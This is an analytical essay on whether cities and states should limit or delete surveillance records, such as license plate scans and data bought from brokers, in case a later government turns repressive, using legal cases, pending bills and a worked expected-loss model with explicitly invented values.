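In June 1940, as German troops neared Paris, the city's police loaded many of their political files onto barges and sent them south. One barge got stuck, and the Germans recovered its files. In 1943 the Dutch resistance attacked the Amsterdam registry but burned only part of it. In late 1989 the Stasi tried to destroy its records. When its shredders broke down, staff tore paper by hand until citizens occupied the offices and stopped them. The staff left about 16,000 sacks of scraps, but most of the archive remained intact.

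Digital files are easier to destroy. An agency that encrypts a database can make every copy unreadable in seconds by deleting the key, as long as nobody has kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. The agency can also split the key among several people so that, for example, a successor would need any three of five to cooperate to restore it.

Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the government was ready to move sensitive data out of Kyiv and wipe its servers if Russian troops threatened the capital. Parliament changed the law to let agencies store data abroad, and officials moved many registers to foreign servers in the following weeks. Kyiv did not fall, so nobody learned whether the wiping would have worked. Estonia has kept copies of important registers in Luxembourg for years, in a data centre with a legal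 status like an embassy's. A copy abroad solves the main problem with deletion, since a country that wipes its pension files at home can restore them later.

Both plans are for a foreign invasion, which has a clear start and an identifiable enemy. An elected government that turned authoritarian would lawfully control the servers in Luxembourg as well as those at home. No country seems to have a published and tested plan for deleting civilian records before a takeover from within. Even if officials recognised the takeover in time, those with the authority to delete the records would work for the people they feared. The power to delete records would also be easy to abuse. The Stasi destroyed evidence of its own crimes, and a corrupt government leaving office could do the same.

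### Records the government can buy

These limits apply only to data the state gathers itself. If a city removed its cameras, its police could still buy license plate scans from a company. Some of those scans come from cameras that repossession firms mount on their cars. Alston and Carugati cite 2022 research which found that ICE had bought or could search driver locations in cities home to about 75 percent of the population, and utility records that could locate three in four adults.

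Some of the data comes from phone apps. In 2020 journalists found that a company whose customers included American defence contractors had been collecting locations from Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app. An official could have used that data to list people who pray, without a census question about religion.

Agencies can reply that it is odd to forbid the police to buy data that any advertiser can buy, and that the data may help them find a kidnapper. The first point is an argument against the market in such data, since a foreign intelligence service can buy it too. There is also reason to hold the police to a stricter rule than advertisers, because the police can arrest people.

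In June 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the protection for location records in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case in which police had used a geofence warrant to find a man who robbed a credit union. Police now conduct a search whenever they gain access to someone's location history through a company, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the six-to-three majority rejected the idea that information phone users share with companies can be "freely passed on to the government" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable.

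That reasoning weakens the third-party doctrine, but police in the case had demanded the data rather than bought it. Courts have not settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location records. A warrant requirement would limit only use, and a future government that defied courts would ignore it.

### Closing the gap in Congress

Government agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, which reformers call the data broker loophole. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have banned these purchases, by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on it. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, is still collecting signatures for a similar law through its petition *Tell Congress*.

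Congress has not even required agencies to disclose what data they buy. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies acquire, including how much of it is sensitive. In November, Sherman (2026) wrote in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal police forces disclose their purchases too. Disclosure would help voters and judges now, but like any oversight, it would end when a government stopped publishing.

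Restrictions on companies' data also differ in how well they would hold up under a hostile government. A ban on selling data to the government leaves the records in place, so a later government can repeal the ban or seize the records. Laws that limit what companies may collect, or make them delete it, leave less to seize. Most of the proposals in Congress are sales bans.

### State barriers to federal access

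A US state can obstruct a hostile federal government because the two answer to different voters. Epstein (2026) makes this case for Massachusetts in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*. He argues that states keep considerable power to restrain surveillance, and that when local police expand their surveillance, "Trump's agencies are often the beneficiaries".

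Massachusetts lawmakers have spent more than a year on a bill to restrict the private data market. The state Senate passed it 40 to 0 in September 2025, and the House passed its own version 146 to 0 in June 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025). WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reports that the House version would ban the sale of precise location data and allow the transfer of some other sensitive data if the consumer agrees.

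The Senate's version is stricter about sales. Amendments described by Senator Joan Lovely's office protect the location data of anyone visiting the state, including people who come for health care, and bar even otherwise exempt businesses from selling sensitive data. The House gave individuals more power to enforce the law by letting them sue large data collectors (Smith, 2026, *House wades in on data privacy*).

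A committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the texts since June. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts accuses technology companies of lobbying to weaken the result. In mid-October, Suresh (2026) still referred to a "future" law in *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law* and urged lawmakers to keep the right to sue. That right could help the law survive a hostile government, which could order the attorney general to drop every case but could not so easily stop thousands of private plaintiffs.

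A separate bill, the PROTECT Act, would restrict the help that state and local officials give to immigration enforcement. ACLU of Massachusetts' *PROTECT Act* (2026) says it would limit police communication with ICE and ban most future agreements that deputise local officers as immigration agents. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Mass. Lawmakers Striking Deal on Bill to Protect Immigrants* (2026) reports that the two chambers agreed on a bill in July. The Supreme Court has long held that the federal government may not order state officials to carry out its programmes, so states have a firm legal basis for refusing to help. But under a 1996 federal law, states may not stop officials from sharing a person's immigration status, and judges disagree about whether that law is valid.

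State barriers have the same weaknesses as other rules:

- Federal agents can demand particular records with a subpoena or warrant, and Congress can override a state privacy law with a national one.
- A rule may not reach everyone with access to the data. Alston and Carugati describe a lawsuit alleging that Oregon's state police let immigration authorities search state databases for years, despite a state law meant to prevent such help.
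- Companies may ignore the rule. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, reports claims that brokers sell to police and immigration agencies in defiance of Maryland's privacy law, one of the country's strictest.

A state that refused to help a hostile federal government would still make its work harder, and refusing to keep the data would make it harder still. Massachusetts has no law on plate readers, but towns there have been choosing on their own not to keep the data. *State lawmakers look to put guardrails on Flock* (Castellani, 2026) reports that 25 of them cancelled their Flock Safety contracts within 18 months. Their residents can still be recorded when they drive through towns that kept the cameras.

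## Weighing an unlikely disaster against everyday benefits

A town that cancels its license plate readers gives up something useful every year to avoid a harm that will probably never happen. People make a similar trade when they buy smoke alarms, but fire services know roughly how often houses burn, while nobody knows how often a rich democracy turns repressive. Two general rules might help a council that has to decide anyway. One is to guard against grave dangers before anyone can prove them, and the other is to take extra care with irreversible choices.

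### The precautionary principle

The first of these rules, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental policy and has a mild and a strong version. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to the mild version, that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against damage that might be serious or irreversible. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted the strong version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under that version, police who wanted a license plate archive would have to prove that no later government would misuse it, which they could never do.

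The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing carries risks too. It would forbid a city to delete its scans, because a murderer might go free, and also forbid the city to keep them, because a future tyranny might use them.

Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. Vivid dangers come to mind more easily, and people dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Both sides of the surveillance debate can make these mistakes. Someone who has just read about the Stasi and someone who remembers 11 September 2001 may each feel that caution clearly supports their own view.

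Sunstein also served with Geoffrey Stone on the White House panel that examined the NSA. In *Managing risks the right way*, a December 2013 column in Korea JoongAng Daily, he notes that it is tempting to defend surveillance as a precaution, since any extra information might help. But he argues that stored information creates a risk of abuse, "if not now or soon, potentially in the future", and that governments should manage all the risks together.

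His panel's recommendation shows that this approach can favour restriction. The President's Review Group advised the government to stop storing the phone records itself, warning that senior officials might one day decide that a massive database of private information was "there for the plucking". The panel was deciding whether the NSA or the phone companies should keep the records, and it counted possible misuse by a future government as one of the risks.

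Adrian Vermeule, one of the two critics of "tyrannophobia", makes a similar case about precautions against the abuse of power. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, sorts the usual objections into four types, all of which apply to deleting surveillance data:

- **Futility:** the limit will fail when people need it, for instance because a new government can repeal it.
- **Jeopardy:** the limit creates other dangers, such as unsolved crimes.
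- **Perversity:** the limit increases the danger it is meant to reduce.
- **Later remedies:** courts and voters can correct abuses as they happen.

Vermeule finds the underlying idea in James Madison's defence of the American constitution, which argued that officials can misuse any power that lets them do good. Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of abuse is greater than zero.

Later remedies are the least convincing of the four here. Vermeule (2014), in *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*, summarises the case for safeguards in advance, a view he opposes: in the extreme, "abuses will immunize themselves from correction". For example, a government could use old plate scans to arrest the people most likely to organise against it. Courts can compensate a driver whom police wrongly stopped, but they can do little once the government controls them.

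### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 economists explained why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how much it was worth if left undeveloped. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) analysed the same problem for a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris.

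Suppose that logging a forest would earn 60, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A planner who must decide today will log it, because 60 is more than the forest's average value of 50. A planner who can wait a year to find out will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing. The average result is then 80, so being able to wait is worth 20, provided that the delay does no harm. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

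A city can delete plate scans later but cannot recover them once they are deleted, which is a reason to keep them. The loss from deleting them is small, though, because old scans seldom help detectives, and a city that changed its mind would have a full archive again after two years. Deleting health registers would be a more serious mistake. The Danish study that found no link between a vaccine and autism needed years of linked records, which nobody could have recreated.

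Keeping the data also becomes irreversible after a takeover, because the old council can't take the archive back from the new government. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to choose afterwards. A city that waits to see whether the country becomes repressive may find out only after it has lost the power to delete the data.

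Sharing the scans is harder to undo than keeping or deleting them, because other agencies may still have copies whatever the city later decides. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports caution about sharing, even for someone who thinks the city should keep its archive.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that every option may carry irreversible losses. In that case the economists' argument doesn't determine which option is better, and the answer depends on how large and how likely the losses are. The extra caution may also matter less than the basic value of what is at stake. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the benefit of waiting to learn mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

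### A model of the plate archive

The five premises of the case for restricting now can be turned into a formula. It estimates how much harm a city should expect, in an average year, from leaving a surveillance system to a possible repressive government:

**Expected yearly loss = h × q × (D × H + P)**

- **h** is the chance each year that a repressive government takes power.
- **q** is the chance that the rules then fail to stop it from using the system.
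- **D** is the number of years it would need to build the system if it had not inherited it.
- **H** is the harm it would do in each year of having the system.
- **P** is the harm it would do with records from before it took power.

D × H is the harm done during the regime's head start. The model includes only those D years because the regime would have had the system by then anyway. P doesn't depend on D, because a regime cannot build an archive of the past, however fast it works.

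The values for the invented city are invented too. Suppose keeping scans for two years brings benefits worth 100 units a year, mostly from solved crimes. A 30-day limit keeps 90 of those units, because detectives mostly need recent scans. Scrapping the cameras would bring no benefits. The rules have an even chance of failing (q = 0.5), and a new government would need a year to install its own cameras (D = 1). Having the existing cameras for that year would let it do 10,000 units of harm, equal to a century of benefits. Two years of old scans would let it do another 10,000. The harm from shorter archives is proportional to their length, so 30 days of scans would allow about 411 units.

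If h is 0.5 percent, the two-year archive has an expected yearly loss of 0.005 × 0.5 × 20,000, or 50 units, which leaves a net benefit of 50. With 30 days of scans, the loss is 0.005 × 0.5 × 10,411, or about 26, which leaves a net benefit of about 64. The table shows the net benefit for three values of h.

| Yearly chance of a repressive government (h) | Keep scans for two years | Keep scans for 30 days | Scrap the cameras |
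|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **90** | 85 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | **64** | 0 |
| 2% | −100 | −14 | **0** |

Keeping scans for two years is best when h, the yearly risk of a repressive government, is below about 0.2 percent. The 30-day limit is best when h is between about 0.2 and 1.7 percent, and scrapping the cameras is best when it is higher. Over twenty years, a yearly risk of 0.2 percent adds up to about a 4 percent chance of a repressive government, and 1.7 percent adds up to about 29 percent.

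Treisman estimates that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in a country like the United States is between nearly zero and 0.6 percent. That range includes the lower threshold and is well below the higher one. It therefore doesn't determine how long the city should keep its scans, but the city has little reason to remove the cameras unless its other values are different. However, a government can be repressive without a breakdown of democracy, and his estimates don't cover that risk.

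The case for the 30-day limit depends on the guess that old scans are rarely useful. If the limit kept less than about 52 of the 100 units of benefit, it would never be the best choice. The city would do better to keep two years of scans if the risk were below 1 percent, and to scrap the cameras if it were higher.

### What replaceability changes

Defenders of surveillance data often say that a dictator would soon build whatever he had not inherited. In the model, this would make D close to zero. If D is exactly zero, the head start disappears and only P is left. Even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, the city would gain 86 units a year from keeping scans for 30 days, and scrapping the cameras would make sense only if h were above 44 percent.

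But the lower threshold stays at 0.2 percent, because a city would leave the same cameras behind whether it kept scans for 30 days or two years. A regime's ability to install new cameras quickly is a good argument against removing the existing ones, but not against deleting old scans.

A larger D has the opposite effect. If the new government needed three years to build the network, scrapping the cameras would be the best choice at any risk above about 0.6 percent. The choice depends more on whether a regime would need three months or three years than on most of the facts people argue about.

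### What each side has to believe

The formula multiplies h by q, so the city needs to know only their product, which is the yearly chance that a repressive government arises and the rules then fail. With these values, the city should choose 30 days over two years if that chance is above roughly one in a thousand, and scrap the cameras if it is above about one in 116.

Supporters of institutions can therefore defend the two-year archive in different ways. Posner and Vermeule think the danger of dictatorship is tiny, so their h is low. Wittes and Cordero focus more on q, since they think law and oversight would restrain officials. If the rules had only a one in ten chance of failing, the city should keep its two-year archive unless h were above about 1 percent, and its cameras unless h were above about 8.6 percent. Critics can accept that a repressive government is unlikely and still oppose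 the archive if they are confident that such a government would ignore the rules.

Someone who accepts a high h and q can still want the longer archive if they think the police need old scans. If a 30-day limit kept only 70 units of benefit, the lower threshold would rise from 0.2 percent to about 0.6 percent.

One set of values can describe only one kind of government, so a careful council could work out the expected loss for each of several kinds and add the results. A mild government would be more likely but would do less harm, while a totalitarian one might do far more harm but would probably have a shorter D.

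### Spending on elections and courts

A society can reduce the expected loss by limiting the data, which lowers P, or by protecting elections and courts, which lowers h and q. Doing one makes the other less valuable. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, keeping data for 30 days instead of two years raises the city's net benefit by 14 units. If protecting elections better halved that risk, the same change would add only 2 units.

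In that sense, people who want to concentrate on institutions are right that the two kinds of protection compete. Halving h would also reduce the risk of all the other harm that a repressive government does, most of which has nothing to do with number plates. If a legislature could greatly reduce h with the money and attention it would otherwise give to data limits, it should.

It seldom has that choice, though, because deleting scans costs little money. The main loss is the benefit the scans would have provided, which is 10 units a year in the example. A city council can change its own retention period in one evening but can do very little about the national risk of dictatorship, so it can treat h as a given and estimate it. The 30-day limit is still worth having at any risk between the two thresholds.

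The two protections can also help each other. An inspector who checks that police obey the rules can also check that they delete the scans. A regime that needs a year to build its own system may face an election or a court ruling in that time. The formula leaves out this second benefit because it treats D and q as independent.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Using the model requires a value for h, but the estimates are poor. One response is to average the possible values. Someone who thinks h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent should use 1.05 percent, which makes the 30-day limit worth 35 units a year and the two-year archive a loss of 5 units a year. Averaging favours caution here because the higher value accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

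People who don't trust even a rough average can compare how far each option could fall short of the best one. At the three risks in the table, the 30-day limit is at most 14 units worse than the best option. Keeping scans for two years is 100 units worse at 2 percent, and scrapping the cameras is 90 units worse at 0.1 percent. This is a good reason to choose the middle option, but it depends on the invented benefits, and someone who chose H or P to suit a conclusion could make any option look best.

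It is easier to find out how useful old scans are than how likely a dictatorship is. Suppose the city thinks a 30-day limit is equally likely to keep 90 or 60 units of benefit. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the limit then has an average net benefit of 49, almost the same as the two-year archive's 50. If the city keeps its archive for one more year while detectives record how old the useful scans are, it can choose the better option from then on and expect about 57 a year. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports keeping the old scans a little longer, as long as the city does the study and acts on it.

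### Harm that does not end

The formula stops counting harm after D years, which assumes that inherited records make no difference once the regime has built its own system. But early arrests might decide whether a regime survives. Suppose a repressive government does a million units of harm a year in total, and two years of old scans give it a one in a thousand chance of lasting an extra ten years. That adds 10,000 units to P and, at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, reduces the archive's net benefit from 50 to 25.

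If AI could make a dictatorship permanent, the harm might have no obvious limit, and even a tiny risk would seem to justify any restriction on surveillance data. The same reasoning would also justify watching everybody to stop an engineered plague from ending civilisation. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies again, because when both harms are unlimited, this reasoning gives no way to choose which to prevent.

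Sunstein also describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which a loss is different in kind and not just large, as people feel when they mourn an extinct species. Adding up units of harm ignores this difference. A death in a prison camp is surely a loss of this kind, and so is the death of someone whose murderer the police could have caught earlier with an old scan. Such losses should make a council reluctant to treat its totals as precise, but they don't favour either side.

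### Who bears the loss

The model adds everyone's gains and losses together, although a repressive government usually picks on particular groups. Suppose the city has 100,000 residents, and 2,000 of them belong to a minority that such a government would persecute. Everyone shares equally in the benefit of the cameras, but the minority bears all of the expected loss. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the groups fare very differently:

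| | Keep scans for two years | Keep scans for 30 days | Scrap the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other residents | **98** | 88 | 0 |
| Minority | −48 | −24 | **0** |
| City as a whole | 50 | **64** | 0 |

If residents voted only in their own interest, the majority would keep the scans for two years. The 30-day limit would be best for the city as a whole, and having no cameras would be best for the minority. Elections are therefore least likely to produce a fair policy when the risk is most concentrated in one group, as Sanchez argued about courts and voters in general. The benefits may be unequal too, since a group at risk of persecution may suffer more crime and want the police to have cameras.

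A council could give extra weight to losses that fall on a few people. Counting the minority's expected loss four times would have the same effect as raising h to 2 percent, and the council should then scrap the cameras. There is no agreed way to choose the weight, but a council that refuses to choose one is in effect counting every unit of harm equally, however few people bear it.

The President's Review Group wrote that officials should never use surveillance, whatever the benefits, to punish political enemies or to burden people because of their religion or ethnicity. A city that keeps license plate scans to solve crimes doesn't break that rule, but it does make it easier for a later government to break it. Because keeping the scans creates a risk of abuse and isn't itself abuse, the rule alone doesn't settle how long the city should keep them.

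### When surveillance changes the risk itself

The formula also leaves out any effect the surveillance system has on h. Poland's 2019 campaign suggests that there may be one, as does Königs's point that information about opponents makes a tyranny easier to establish. A very small effect would change the result. If a repressive government lasted ten years and did a million units of harm a year, an archive that raised its yearly chance of taking power by one in a million would add 10 units of expected harm a year, which equals the city's entire gain from keeping scans for two years instead of 30 days.

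Surveillance might also lower h. Vermeule quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a country that limited its army out of fear of its own rulers could lose its liberty to a foreign invader. Similarly, an attack that police could have prevented may frighten voters into accepting emergency powers. Vermeule has also suggested that limits on presidents might provoke the abuses they are meant to prevent, though *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of his book, is highly sceptical of the idea.

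No study could detect a one-in-a-million change in the risk of dictatorship, and one city's license plate scans probably affect the risk even less. But a national system that can read the messages of opposition politicians, journalists and judges could plausibly affect it much more, and this effect may outweigh everything else in the formula. For a legislature considering such a system, the number of crimes it solves matters less than whether a government could use it to stay in power.
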